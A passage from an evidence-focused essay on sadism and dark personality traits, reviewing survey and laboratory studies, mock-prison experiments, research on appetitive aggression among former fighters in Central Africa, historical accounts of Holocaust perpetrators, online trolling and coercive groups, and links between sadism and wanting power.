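Differences between countries suggest that circumstances can shape dark traits over the long run. *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries* (Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues, 2025), the comparison of 183 countries mentioned earlier, found that people scored higher on the dark factor where corruption, inequality, poverty and violence were worse. The data on these conditions came from about 20 years before people took the questionnaire, according to the University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality*. The same pattern appeared across the 50 American states, in a sample of about 144,000 people.

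Measuring the conditions earlier makes it less likely that selfish people caused them. But countries that were poor and corrupt 20 years ago often still are, so the people surveyed may have been reacting to the society they lived in when surveyed, rather than showing a lasting effect of growing up in a corrupt one. A better test would compare people who moved from a violent country to a peaceful one at different ages. If childhood matters most, those who moved at 25 should keep higher scores than those who moved at five.

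Harsh conditions may not all affect dark traits in the same direction. PsyPost's *Scientists identify ecological factors that predict dark personality traits across 48 countries* describes another comparison, which covered the dark triad but not sadism. Where disease is common, groups may depend more on strict norms and cooperation, which could make manipulative behaviour less common. Exposure to natural disasters while growing up was associated with larger differences between men and women in all three traits.

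Even modest differences between societies could change how many people are extremely sadistic. If, hypothetically, bad conditions raised a country's average sadism by a fifth of a standard deviation, the share of people above the original top-2% threshold would rise to about 3.2%.

### Whether people want to change

Someone who approves of their own cruelty has no reason to try to get rid of it, as someone who dislikes it might. Moshagen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this. They described a caring, fair and kind person to 498 people, then asked how much they wanted to have these traits and how important the traits were to their sense of who they were. People with higher dark factor scores cared much less about being like this, with correlations between −0.65 and −0.73 depending on the questionnaire version.

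This suggests that many people with dark traits are fairly comfortable with them. But the correlation only compares people with one another. Someone with a high score might value kindness less than most people do and still wish to be kinder than they are. The result also concerns selfishness and malice in general, and a sadist might feel more or less ashamed than a cheat.

People can also hold beliefs that make their wishes seem reasonable. Dark factor scores correlated at more than 0.9 with seeing the world as a ruthless struggle in which might makes right. Horsten and colleagues quote a statement from the dark factor questionnaires that people who get mistreated have usually brought it on themselves. Someone who believes that could want many people to suffer, see it as justice, and find nothing wrong with wanting it. This kind of conditional sadism might last as long as the belief does,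 so changing the belief could reduce it more than appealing to the person's conscience would. This doesn't tell us whether the belief or the sadism would survive long and careful reflection.

Unhappiness might give some people a motive to change. In Braig and colleagues' study, people with higher dark triad scores were slightly more depressed (correlations of 0.15 to 0.17), and those whose scores fell tended to become less depressed. This doesn't show that becoming kinder made them happier, because a better job or relationship could have caused both changes, and people in a good mood may describe themselves more favorably.

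Anyone who evaluates a treatment for sadism has to allow for turnover among the highest scorers. If a programme recruited people from the top 2% and the retest correlation were 0.7, their average score would fall from 2.4 to 1.7 standard deviations above the mean even if the programme did nothing. To show that a treatment works, researchers would need to assign some equally high scorers to go without it. Preferably, they would also ask people who know each participant whether he or she has become less cruel, since patients hoping for release have an incentive to learn which answers the staff want to hear.

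## Experiments that change the situation

Follow-up studies can show that people's sadism scores change, but not why. An experimenter can test a possible cause by randomly choosing who experiences it. If those people then behave more cruelly than the rest, the experience is probably the reason. It is harder to tell what the experience changed, because they may enjoy others' suffering more, do more harm without enjoying it, or just admit to wishes they had all along.

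### Pictures of injured hands

Themelidis and Davies (2021), in *Creating evil*, tried to make people temporarily more sadistic by showing them photographs. They recruited 323 adults online, about two-thirds of them women, and had everyone take the VAST. Half then looked at 20 pictures of hands being injured by an everyday object, either accidentally or through self-harm, while the other half saw 20 matching pictures of unharmed hands. Everyone gave each picture an "empathy rating", which was meant to make them think about how the person felt, and then answered the SSIS.

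The two groups' average SSIS scores didn't differ significantly until Themelidis and Davies adjusted for people's initial VAST scores. That isn't suspicious in itself, because the VAST scores explained about three-quarters of the variation in later SSIS scores, and removing that variation makes a small effect much easier to detect. But the effect was small, with the pictures accounting for 3.6% of the variation that VAST scores left unexplained, or about 1% of the total.

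People who were already fairly sadistic accounted for most of it. On the five-point scales, the published regression implies roughly:

difference between groups = 0.20 + 0.21 × (initial score − average initial score)

Seeing injuries raised the later score by about 0.2 points for someone with an average initial score, by about 0.4 for someone a point above average, and hardly at all for someone a point below. The low scorers may have changed more than the SSIS could measure, since a person who feels very slightly crueller can still answer "not at all like me" to a statement about hurting people.

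Themelidis and Davies used different questionnaires before and after so that people wouldn't repeat their earlier answers. The groups can still be compared fairly, but we can't tell how much any individual changed. Empathising with unharmed hands for 20 rounds may also have made the other group slightly kinder. The evidence that the pictures affected women more than men is weaker still, because that analysis included only people who saw injuries. It shows that women scored higher on the SSIS than men with the same VAST score, which could happen without any pictures if men agree more readily with the VAST's statements about violent games.

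Reynolds (2020) points out in *Viewing images of injuries can enhance people's sadistic tendencies* that the study didn't measure behaviour and that participants answered the SSIS straight after seeing the pictures. They also weren't asked whether they had enjoyed the pictures. Participants knew beforehand that the study included an attempt to influence them, and some may have felt freer to admit to unpleasant thoughts after looking at injuries. The experiment is therefore evidence that a situation can briefly change what people with sadistic interests report, but not good evidence that it can create those interests in people who lack them.

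### Boredom

*On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2020) argues that boredom sometimes makes people cruel. In surveys of 1,780 people, those who were easily bored reported more sadism, and further surveys found similar links among internet trolls, soldiers and parents. *I enjoy hurting my classmates* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of 0.36 between boredom and sadistic behavior in schools. These correlations don't show that boredom causes cruelty, because students who like tormenting their classmates may find everything else at school dull by comparison.

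The experiments, with 4,097 people in total, are more informative. *People behave more sadistically when they're bored* (Young, 2022) describes the maggot experiment mentioned earlier in more detail. Participants handed in their phones and sat in a cubicle with three named maggots, watching 20 minutes of either a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps. Twelve of the 13 people who used the grinder were watching the waterfall. If the 129 participants were split evenly, that is about 18% of the bored waterfall group and under 2% of the documentary group. Such a gap would very rarely arise by chance, though more than four-fifths of the waterfall group still left the maggots alone. Those who used the grinder tended to report pleasure or satisfaction.

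In the other experiments, people watched a boring or an interesting video online and could change the payment that another participant would supposedly receive. When they could cut or raise it, boredom led to more cuts only among people with high sadism scores. When they could only cut it or leave it unchanged, boredom led to more cuts among everyone, including people with the lowest sadism scores.

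The version with a kind option is the better test of sadism. A bored person who can only cut someone's pay or do nothing may cut it just to make something happen, and Pfattheicher and colleagues found that a desire for novelty and excitement helped explain the effect. If the person can also raise the pay, they can make something happen without hurting anyone. Those who still cut it are more likely to want to do harm.

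A later and stricter test didn't confirm the effect. For *On the relation between boredom and social behavior* (2025), Müller-Boysen, Pirla and Pfattheicher registered their hypotheses and design before collecting data. In their experiment, 3,568 people in Britain watched a five-minute video of either a motionless stone or two magicians. During the video, participants could spend a 50-pence bonus on clicking pictures, at 10 pence a click. Clicking some pictures cut another person's pay, clicking others raised it, and clicking pictures of animals had no effect on anyone. Different groups saw different combinations of these pictures.

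The stone was extremely boring, but it didn't make people noticeably nastier. When the only alternative was clicking on animals, bored people made 0.39 harmful clicks on average and the others made 0.36. When people could also raise someone's pay, the averages were 0.21 for bored people and 0.25 for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. People with higher scores on the dark factor, D, made more harmful clicks whether they were bored or not.

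When people had no kind option, boredom may have increased harm more among those with very high D scores. It added about 0.28 harmful clicks for someone two standard deviations above average, compared with 0.03 for someone average. But this pattern was significant only when the researchers put back the participants they had excluded, mostly for inattention. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, personality mattered only when people did have a kind option. Those experiments measured sadism rather than D, which might explain some of the disagreement. It would be unwise to rely on either pattern.

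Müller-Boysen and colleagues offer several reasons for the weaker result. Harming others cost money this time, the video was short, and participants knew when it would end and couldn't see their victims' disappointment. The sample was also unusually kind, with an average D score of 1.85 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among the website visitors described earlier. This may have been because less pleasant people declined to take part in a study that might be dull.

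Lee (2025) found the opposite effect in *Boredom as a Motivator of Pain Infliction in Psychopathy*. In an online game that let players inflict physical pain, boredom made people with more psychopathic traits less aggressive.

These experiments suggest that boredom leads to harm mainly when harm is free and there is little else to do. The earlier finding that people destroyed less money when they had another task is consistent with this. A guard on a long night shift faces these conditions more often than a ruler, who can have almost any entertainment he likes. Boredom could still lead a ruler to harm people if he has grown tired of everything else, but experiments that bore people with a five-minute video can't test that.

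### Killing again

Harming someone once may make it easier to do so again. Martens and colleagues had people first grind either one bug or five. Those who had ground five killed more when they could then choose for themselves. *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that this happened only if people believed the bugs were really dying, which rules out the explanation that they had just had more practice with the machine.

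In *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm*, Martens and Kosloff (2012) looked for the same effect within individuals. They left 50 students alone, one at a time, with 21 woodlice. Each student had two 12-second rounds to drop as many as they wanted into the grinder. Half the students knew that the woodlice would survive, and they put in an average of about 5.5 in both rounds. The others believed they were killing the woodlice, and their average rose from 4.6 in the first round to 5.4 in the second.

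The students who thought they were killing ended up at about the same speed as those who knew they weren't. This looks more like reluctance wearing off than a growing appetite for killing. Martens and Kosloff similarly think people get used to killing and also kill more to justify what they have already done, though they mention excitement and a feeling of power as other possibilities.

The better mood of people who had started with five bugs could be enjoyment, but it could equally be relief that the task was less horrible than they expected. Lobbestael and colleagues suggest that repeated harm might first dull a person's feelings and eventually lead them to enjoy it. Twenty-four seconds with a coffee grinder is far too short to test whether that enjoyment develops. The averages also don't show whether most students sped up a little or a few sped up a lot. The experiments are evidence of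 a change in behaviour among ordinary students who weren't selected for cruelty, and that change could be dangerous even if none of them enjoyed the task.

### Who the victim is

People's attitudes to a victim can affect how much harm they do without affecting how much they enjoy it. Lobbestael and colleagues describe an experiment from their own laboratory in which they gave some people a favourable attitude to bugs and others an unfavourable one before the grinding task. Those with the unfavourable attitude killed more bugs but didn't report enjoying it more. Some of the difference may have arisen because the favourable attitude made people kill fewer bugs.

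Feeling similar to the victim also seems to restrain people. In Martens and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw themselves as more like bugs killed fewer bugs when they could set their own pace. Other experimenters have made people less aggressive towards a stranger by telling them they share a first name, birthday or fingerprint type. If such a trivial similarity can restrain people, propaganda that portrays a group as vermin might remove a restraint without making anyone sadistic. But that is a guess from experiments with mild harm, and people's feelings about woodlice may be a poor guide to their feelings about human beings.

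Whether the victim can fight back matters too. Themelidis and Davies cite a 2012 thesis by Buckels, in which people who behave sadistically in everyday life were more likely to attack someone who didn't fight back, and stopped if the victim responded aggressively. Fear of retaliation stops such people from causing suffering, but it probably doesn't make them enjoy it any less. A sadist's good behaviour among equals is therefore weak evidence of how he would treat people at his mercy.

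Lobbestael and colleagues also describe an experiment with a public goods game, in which players put money into a fund that benefits everyone. Some players pay to punish others for contributing generously, which makes little sense as a way to encourage cooperation. Participants told to follow their gut did this more than those told to weigh the pros and cons. Lobbestael and colleagues take this to mean that sadism works through quick, intuitive reactions. It could also mean that people who stop to think notice that the punishment wastes their money, and so punish less even though they still want to do it.

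### Two mock prisons

The best-known claim that a situation can make ordinary people sadistic comes from the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues had students play guards and prisoners in a mock prison. Themelidis and Davies summarise a later account by Haney and Zimbardo, in which all the guards humiliated prisoners and became more aggressive over time, but only a small group seemed to enjoy it. Haney and Zimbardo saw no sign that this group had been predisposed to sadism.

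Even taken at face value, this account doesn't show that the prison made most guards sadistic, because most of them did harm without seeming to enjoy it. The claim about predisposition is also weak. The sadism questionnaires described earlier did not exist until decades after the experiment, so a guard who had always enjoyed humiliating people could easily have gone unnoticed before it began.

Later critics also found that the researchers had influenced the guards' behaviour, and reportedly reprimanded those who were too lenient. If some guards were lenient, the role alone hadn't made everyone cruel. The researchers' coaching makes the experiment stronger evidence that people will mistreat others when someone in charge wants them to, and weaker evidence that being made a guard is enough. But coaching doesn't explain very well why some guards seemed to have fun. They may have enjoyed the cruelty,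 or playing a part for an appreciative audience.

The BBC prison study put another group of volunteers in a mock prison about thirty years later, with very different results. The prisoners formed a cohesive group, the guards didn't abuse them, and the researchers found no effect of the prison on sadistic traits. This contradicts the idea that prison guards inevitably become cruel. The contrast doesn't prove that coaching caused the difference, because the studies also differed in people, country and decade, and each had only one prison. People who live together influence one another, so 11 cruel guards in one prison are closer to one observation than to 11.

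Neither study can be used to estimate what percentage of people would become sadistic as guards. The safest conclusion from the Stanford experiment is that pressure from those in charge led many people to behave cruelly and a few to visibly enjoy it.

### Following other people's example

The experimental evidence on pressure from peers is much better. *Social contagion of ethnic hostility* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2018) used a version of the joy-of-destruction game described earlier to study teenagers in a part of Slovakia with a history of hostility towards the Roma. The Jordan Times reported that the 327 pupils were 13 to 15 years old, came from the Slovak majority and received two euros each. A pupil could pay 20 cents to halve a rival's money.

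The pupils then played in groups of three and chose one after another, so the second and third knew what had gone before. They didn't meet their rivals, but saw a list of 20 names that were typical either of the Slovak majority or of the Roma. Informed Comment (2018) gives the results for Roma rivals:

| Who was choosing | What earlier choosers had done | Share who harmed Roma rivals |
|---|---|---|
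| Second pupil | First was peaceful | 19% |
| Second pupil | First was destructive | 77% |
| Third pupil | At least one was peaceful | 18% |
| Third pupil | Both were destructive | 88% |

If the second choosers in the two situations were otherwise alike, one classmate's example changed what at least 58% of them did (77 − 19). This is by far the largest effect in any of these experiments, and the only one that clearly changed what a majority did. One peaceful pupil also seems to have been enough to keep most third choosers peaceful, even if the other earlier chooser had been destructive.

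The pupils also followed destructive examples against other Slovaks, but less than half as readily as against Roma. When their classmates were peaceful, they treated Roma and Slovak rivals alike, so researchers who saw only peaceful groups would have found no sign of prejudice.

The experiment doesn't show where the hostility came from. Many pupils may have disliked Roma all along but hidden it until someone else acted first. In a separate task, Bauer and colleagues asked how socially appropriate it was to destroy someone's money. People didn't generally rate this as more acceptable when the victim was Roma, but their ratings for Roma victims depended more on the circumstances. That fits the idea that a destructive classmate makes others feel permitted to do something they were already partly willing to do.

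It also doesn't show that anyone enjoyed the harm. A 14-year-old may go along with classmates because he doesn't want to look soft. But the victims lose the money whatever the motive. A sadism questionnaire would probably not have identified the pupils who joined in, because most pupils did so under the right conditions.

*Shifting Punishment on Minorities* (2023), a later paper by the same researchers (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues), tested whether people take out their anger on innocent bystanders. Participants in Slovakia punished Roma and Slovak bystanders alike when nobody had harmed anyone, but when someone had harmed a member of their own group, they punished innocent Roma more than twice as much as innocent Slovaks.

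This matters for conditional sadism because a person with a real grievance against one individual can still punish someone else for it, and the experiment suggests that members of a disliked minority are the most likely targets. The punishers may not have wanted suffering for its own sake, but their idea of who deserved punishment included people who had plainly done nothing wrong.

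## Cruelty in war, in camps and online

Slovak pupils in the experiment could at most halve a stranger's earnings. Armed men in civil wars have had whole villages at their mercy, often with little fear of punishment. Their commanders and comrades could still restrain them somewhat, but they had far more power than any experimenter could allow.

### Fighters who enjoy violence

Appetitive aggression is violence that the perpetrator finds exciting or rewarding in itself. Thomas Elbert, Roland Weierstall and other researchers at the University of Konstanz have studied it in former fighters, mainly in Uganda, Burundi and the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. In *For the Love of Battle*, Elbert quotes a fighter who missed the power of being a soldier and said, "Sometimes I killed people just for the fun of it."

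The researchers measure it with the Appetitive Aggression Scale. An interviewer asks 15 questions and rates the person's agreement with each from 0 to 4, so the total runs from 0 to 60. One question, "Is it exciting for you if you make an opponent really suffer?", nearly matches the definition of a sadistic preference. Others are about getting carried away once fighting starts, or no longer caring about being killed. A man who loves danger could agree with those without any interest in anyone's suffering. Some of the questions are based on the criteria for addiction, according to *Appetitive aggression in former combatants* by Hecker, Hermenau and colleagues. A high total therefore shows a strong attraction to violence, and sadism may be only part of that.

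Answers to single questions are easier to interpret. Of 215 former fighters interviewed in Goma, in eastern Congo, 46% agreed that it can be satisfying to harm others, and 45% disagreed. About 41% said that once they start beating someone it is difficult to stop, and 8% said that attacking people was sexually arousing. For many of the 46%, the preference is probably conditional, since a man who agreed could have been thinking of the soldiers who burned down his village.

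The share who found harm satisfying also varied by armed group. It was 59% among men from the Mai-Mai, a collection of local Congolese militias, and 30% among men from the FDLR, a Rwandan Hutu rebel force. Such a large gap is hard to explain if a fixed proportion of men enjoy hurting people wherever they serve. But the FDLR men may have been more guarded in their answers, because some of their leaders were facing prosecution abroad.

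Counting everyone who scores above zero makes appetitive aggression look much more common. Hermenau, Hecker and colleagues (2013), in *Growing up in armed groups*, report that only 2% of men who had joined as children, and 7% of those who had joined as adults, showed none. However, a man scores above zero if he disagrees only slightly, rather than completely, with a single question. The child recruits averaged 27.2, or 1.8 per question, just below the neutral answer of 2.

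The table compares these men with the samples in Weierstall, Schalinski and colleagues (2012), *When combat prevents PTSD symptoms*, and Nandi, Crombach and colleagues (2015), *Predictors of posttraumatic stress and appetitive aggression in active soldiers*.

| Sample | Men | Average score (0 to 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda, not abducted, or for less than a day | 41 | 13.8 |
| Uganda, abducted by the Lord's Resistance Army | 42 | 20.8 |
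| Eastern Congo, joined as adults | 74 | 19.6 |
| Eastern Congo, joined before 18 | 126 | 27.2 |
| Burundi, active soldiers | 554 | 19.8 |
| Burundi, former fighters | 391 | 28.4 |

Women can score high on appetitive aggression too. *Appetitive Aggression in Women*, a comparison of male and female fighters, concludes that experiencing it probably depends more on how much violence people have committed than on their sex.

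### Does killing create the appetite?

The number of kinds of violence a man had committed, such as assault, rape or killing, predicted his score better than anything else the researchers measured. It accounted for 22% of the variation among Hecker and colleagues' 200 Congolese fighters. Among the 83 young men in Uganda, the offences they reported accounted for about half of the variation. Köbach, Nandi and colleagues found the same pattern in former Burundian soldiers (*Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress*, 2015).

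This could mean that people learn to enjoy violence by committing it, or that people who already enjoy it commit more. Candour may also explain some of the association, because a man willing to admit to a rape is probably also willing to admit that he liked fighting.

The Ugandan comparison is the best evidence that war itself creates some of the appetite for violence. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel force, abducted its child soldiers, so they hadn't joined because they liked violence. Yet they scored seven points higher than young men from the same area whom the rebels had never taken or had held for less than a day. Half of them had spent three months or less with the rebels, and on average they had been home for almost nine years. If the abduction caused the difference, a fairly short period of violence can affect people for a long time. But the samples were small (the 95% confidence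 interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 13 points), and the rebels may have picked tougher boys or kept the tougher ones longer.

Some men also appear to have had an appetite for violence before they joined. In Hecker and colleagues' sample, 69% of the quarter with the highest scores had joined without being abducted, compared with 36% of the quarter with the lowest. Of all the volunteers, 45% said one reason they joined was that they wanted to be fighters. Others joined to defend their families, to escape poverty or to avoid being abducted by a different group, so volunteering is only a rough sign of a taste for violence.

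Time in an armed group made little difference to the scores. The top and bottom quarters of scorers had both served about seven years on average. Hecker and colleagues take this as a sign that the high scorers already had an appetite for aggression when they joined. It could equally mean that most of the change happens early, perhaps with a man's first few killings, then levels off. Years of service are also a poor measure of violence, since one man may spend five years carrying supplies while another takes part in a massacre in his first week.

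In *Analyzing the microfoundations of human violence in the DRC*, Haer, Banholzer and colleagues (2013) asked 95 former fighters how often they had fought as well as how long they had served, to try to separate the two. The number of fights predicted appetitive aggression, but years of service didn't. The effect was small, roughly one point on the scale per hundred fights, and many of the men could only guess how often they had fought.

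Among abducted fighters, those who had been paid for fighting scored about eight points higher than those who hadn't, though this result comes from only 29 men. Among volunteers, money made little difference, but those who still felt close to their comrades scored higher. Commanders may be able to encourage a taste for violence by paying for it, or they may have paid the fighters who were already keenest.

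Men who joined as children scored higher on appetitive aggression than men who joined as adults, by more than half a standard deviation in Hermenau and colleagues' sample. Some of that gap may come from their age at the interview, when the child recruits were about 21 and the adult recruits about 31. Scores on the dark factor fall by about 0.2 standard deviations per decade. If appetitive aggression falls at a similar rate, age would explain over a third of the gap.

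It isn't clear that the youngest recruits are affected most. In *Sensitive Periods for Developing a Robust Trait of Appetitive Aggression*, Köbach and Elbert (2015) analysed interviews with another 95 Congolese fighters. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to rank predictors of appetitive aggression by how much each improved the prediction. Being in an armed group at 16 or 17 improved it somewhat, while being in one between the ages of 6 and 14 hardly did. The number of kinds of violence a fighter had committed was a much stronger predictor, with an importance score of 66, against less than 3 for any single age. The exact ages are uncertain because the 95 people were spread over so many of them.

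Officers in the Goma interviews were more likely than ordinary soldiers to say they found it hard to stop beating someone (60% against 39%), but sergeants and corporals were not (34%). Armed groups may promote their most violent members, or having subordinates may remove restraints. Hecker and colleagues found no link between rank and the total score once they accounted for violence committed, so the difference is weak evidence for either explanation.

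### Who gets interviewed

Most of the Congolese interviewees were deserters. Men who loved the war had less reason to leave it, so the interviews probably missed some of the most enthusiastic fighters. But a 20-year-old who has just left a militia may exaggerate how fearsome he was.

In Burundi, the active soldiers scored almost nine points lower than the former fighters, but they had committed far less violence. Once Nandi and colleagues adjusted for violence committed and traumatic experiences, the active soldiers scored higher. The soldiers were preparing for a peacekeeping mission in Somalia, and some of the interviewers were psychologists from their own army, so the soldiers may have held back in their answers.

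Nobody measured these men before they fought, which is the biggest gap in this research. The studies also come largely from one group of researchers using one scale, and two of the Congolese papers analyse the same 200 men, so the agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it looks.

### From distress to pleasure

Baumeister and Campbell (1999), in *The Intrinsic Appeal of Evil*, describe three sources of satisfaction in violence: pleasure in seeing the victim suffer, a thrill that relieves boredom, and revenge on someone who has threatened the perpetrator's high opinion of themselves. Only the first is sadism. In *Evil*, Baumeister concludes that most perpetrators don't enjoy what they do, at least at first. He bases this on experiments about small transgressions and a close reading of accounts by murderers, rapists and torturers, and these sources can't reliably show what percentage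 of perpetrators enjoy it.

Baumeister and Campbell suggest an opponent-process model to explain how someone might come to enjoy cruelty. In the general theory, which the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit set out in 1974, a strong feeling triggers an opposite one that brings a person back to normal. The opposite feeling starts late, fades slowly and grows with repetition. For example, a novice parachutist is terrified during the jump and relieved afterwards. After many jumps, the terror is mild and the relief has become elation.

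Applied to cruelty, the model works like this:

feeling during the act = rebound − distress

feeling just afterwards = rebound

Suppose that hurting someone causes the perpetrator 10 units of distress and that the rebound is 2 units the first time. He feels −8 during the act and +2 afterwards. If the rebound grows to 9 after many acts, he feels −1 during the act and +9 afterwards. His conscience may still cause him 10 units of distress, but he can now look forward to a larger rebound.

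Former fighters' memories fit this to some extent. They describe violence as frightening at first, then normal and eventually exciting, according to *Aggression inoculates against PTSD symptom severity*. It also fits that violent acts matter rather than years served, since the rebound should grow with each act. But simpler explanations fit equally well. Fear fades with practice, comrades praise a man for killing, and he may gradually adopt their view of the victims. People also remember their past in ways that fit who they have become.

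The model makes two more distinctive predictions, and the laboratory evidence described earlier goes against both. It predicts that pleasure comes mainly after the act, but people with high sadism scores enjoyed hurting others at the time and felt worse afterwards. It also predicts that callous people get less pleasure from harm, because they have less distress to rebound from, but in the experiment with bugs and noise, coldhearted people enjoyed grinding bugs the most. These are weak tests, because each participant did only a little mild harm and the model describes the effects of a lot of repetition. Perhaps some people enjoy cruelty from the start and others learn to, in which case the model would apply only to the second group.

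A proper test would require following the same people through many harmful acts and recording how they felt during and after each. No ethics committee would allow such a study if the harm were serious. Researchers could survey army recruits before their first combat and again after each tour, but the evidence so far comes from one interview per person, long after the event.

Distress doesn't reliably restrain beginners either. Among abducted men in Uganda, those who found violence more appealing had fewer symptoms of trauma, unless they had been through a great many life-threatening events. Hecker and colleagues didn't find this link in their first analysis of the Congolese fighters, but their later paper, *Aggression inoculates against PTSD symptom severity*, reports it for men whose exposure to trauma stayed below a certain level. If the finding is right, the men who most enjoy violence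 may also suffer least from having committed it.

### Eager killers, compliers and refusers

Christopher Browning's history *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes how the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 responded differently to the same orders. The battalion had about 500 Germans, many of them middle-aged, and served in occupied Poland. In July 1942, at the village of Józefów, it had orders to shoot about 1,500 Jews. The commander first offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, and others asked to be released or slipped away after the shooting started.

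Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to shoot avoided doing so, and that at least 80% carried on. Over the following months, he writes, a core of increasingly enthusiastic killers volunteered for firing squads and for hunts for Jews in hiding. A larger group shot when told to but didn't look for opportunities, and fewer than a fifth refused or evaded. He doesn't estimate what percentage were enthusiasts, so the 80% measures compliance and can't be read as the share of men who enjoyed killing.

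Even volunteering doesn't prove enjoyment, since a man might want promotion or believe he was doing his duty. Gratuitous cruelty is better evidence. Before a massacre at Łomazy, a drunk lieutenant named Hartwig Gnade picked out elderly Jewish men, made them crawl naked on the ground and told his subordinates to beat them with clubs. None of this helped carry out the killing. A year earlier, Gnade had taken his men out of Minsk on a night train so that they wouldn't have to take part in a shooting. He may have concealed his cruelty before Łomazy, but it seems more likely that he changed once he had helpless victims and nobody to stop him.

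Browning's main sources are interrogations of 210 former battalion members, which West German prosecutors conducted in the 1960s and early 1970s. The men had good reason to describe themselves as reluctant, because admitting to cruelty could help convict them of murder. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same records for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), disregarded most of the testimony in which the men excused themselves. He concluded that they had generally killed willingly, out of hatred of Jews. Such hatred could include a strong conditional wish for Jews to suffer, or only a wish to be rid of them, and the records rarely show which.

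Ella Lingens, an Austrian doctor held at Auschwitz, recalled few sadists among the SS guards and thought that no more than 5% or 10% were criminals by nature. Unlike most people who make such estimates, she had seen the guards at work. But this was only her impression, and she couldn't have known what most of them felt. Survivors remember the most vicious guards best, which biases estimates upward, but many of the people who met those guards did not live to testify, which biases estimates downward.

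In the interviews in Goma, Congo, 81% of the men had heard orders to attack civilian settlements, so obedience could explain many of those attacks. Rape was also widespread, but only 13% had heard orders to commit it. Most of the men said rape happened because fighters were out of control, and more than half said it happened when fighters were in small groups. Neither explanation requires that fighters wanted their victims to suffer, but the men had an interest in making rape sound like a loss of control.

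### Trolling

People can torment strangers online without weapons or official authority, and with little risk of being identified. Trolling means provoking or upsetting people online for amusement. *Troll story* (Volkmer, Gaube and colleagues, 2023) lists 16 earlier results on the association between trolling and sadism, all positive. It also cites a meta-analysis with an average correlation of 0.52, which means that trolling and sadism share about 27% of their variation.

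Some of this is built into the questionnaires, because a common trolling scale includes the statement "Although some people think my posts/comments are offensive, I think they are funny", and several sadism scales also ask about laughing at people. One result in the list avoids part of the problem because it concerns what people did in a chat room, where sadism was associated with trolling and psychopathy was not.

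Volkmer and colleagues tested whether rejection makes people want to troll. They gave questionnaires to 1,026 German speakers, mostly young women, and included or excluded them in an online task. Exclusion generally had no effect on how much people wanted to troll, and it slightly reduced the wish among those who most wanted to. Higher sadism and psychopathy scores went with a stronger wish to troll, but they did little to explain weaker wishes, and occasional trolls may just be bored or in a bad mood.

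Anonymity seems to matter more than rejection. In the chat-room study that linked trolling to sadism, people posted more trolling comments when nobody could identify them. The meta-analysis also found that sadism is more closely related to aggression online than offline. This would fit the idea that fear of the consequences normally holds some sadistic people back. It may also be that even fairly kind people might go further online than in person because they don't see their victims' faces.

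### Groups that coerce self-harm

Most trolls are satisfied by an angry reply, but a few online groups go much further. In March 2025 the FBI warned of networks, including one known as 764, whose members befriend children and other vulnerable people and then blackmail them into hurting themselves or animals on camera. Members share the recordings with one another. Britain's National Crime Agency said the same month that reports of such groups had risen sixfold between 2022 and 2024, though some of the rise may reflect police and parents learning what to look for.

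These cases are hard to explain as callousness, because someone who forces a stranger to cut herself usually makes no money from it and is asking for her pain. According to the FBI, some members want sexual gratification, some want status or belonging, and others want to spread fear and chaos. A teenager who joins in to impress the group may not enjoy the suffering himself. But cruelty can earn him status only if other members admire or enjoy it, so at least some of them probably do.

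Police reports can show that such groups exist and how they work, but not what share of internet users would join one. Investigators see only the cases that victims report or officers uncover, and many victims are too frightened or ashamed to tell anyone. The number of victims is also a poor measure of the number of sadists, since one person with a few accounts can blackmail many children.

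## Sadism among people who hold power

A member of an online blackmail group may have power over a few teenagers, while a ruler can have power over millions of people. Sadism could be more common among rulers than among the people they rule if sadistic people are more likely to gain power or if power makes people crueller. The evidence comes mostly from students, managers, minor politicians and accounts of dictators.

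### Who wants power

People with higher sadism scores want power somewhat more than others do. For a master's thesis, *The Dark Tetrad Empowered*, Houston (2018) gave 300 students the SSIS and a questionnaire on power. One part measured the need for power, meaning the wish for a position that lets one punish people or force them to do things. This need correlated at 0.26 with sadism, 0.27 with Machiavellianism, 0.33 with psychopathy and 0.65 with narcissism. Another part measured the wish to influence people without forcing them, which did not correlate significantly with sadism (−0.09). This may explain why Paulhus and colleagues found sadism unrelated to dominance, since the statements they used to measure dominance were about status and respect rather than coercion.

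Narcissism could account for much of the link between sadism and the need for power. In other research, sadism and narcissism correlate at about 0.26. If the same were true of Houston's students, the correlation between sadism and the need for power would be only about 0.12 among equally narcissistic people.

Even a weak correlation between sadism and wanting power can matter when very few people reach the top. Suppose that power went only to the 1% of people who wanted it most. With a correlation of 0.26 and both traits normally distributed, about 8% of them would be "extreme sadists", meaning people in the top 2% of the population on sadism. That is four times their share of the population. If power went to the 10% who wanted it most, the figure would be about 5%. But people also need allies, money, competence and luck to gain power, and each of these weakens the effect of wanting it.

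Some followers may help people with dark traits gain power. *Leadership and the dark triad of personality* reports two surveys and an experiment in which people who felt unsure of who they were gave more support to leaders with psychopathic traits. In three other experiments, the same uncertainty made people with dark traits more hostile, which made them keener to lead. If political upheaval makes many people unsure of themselves, it could increase both the number of people with dark traits who want to lead and the support they receive. The experiments didn't test this on a national scale.

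### German candidates

The largest set of dark trait scores from politicians is in *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?* (Maier, Dian and Oschatz, 2022), based on 1,632 usable replies from candidates surveyed after six German state elections in 2021 and 2022. The candidates averaged 2.50 out of 5 on a six-statement measure of the dark factor, D. This was 0.5 to 0.7 points, or 0.7 to 1 standard deviations, above the average for a sample of German students. The gap is more striking because D usually falls with age and the candidates averaged 45.

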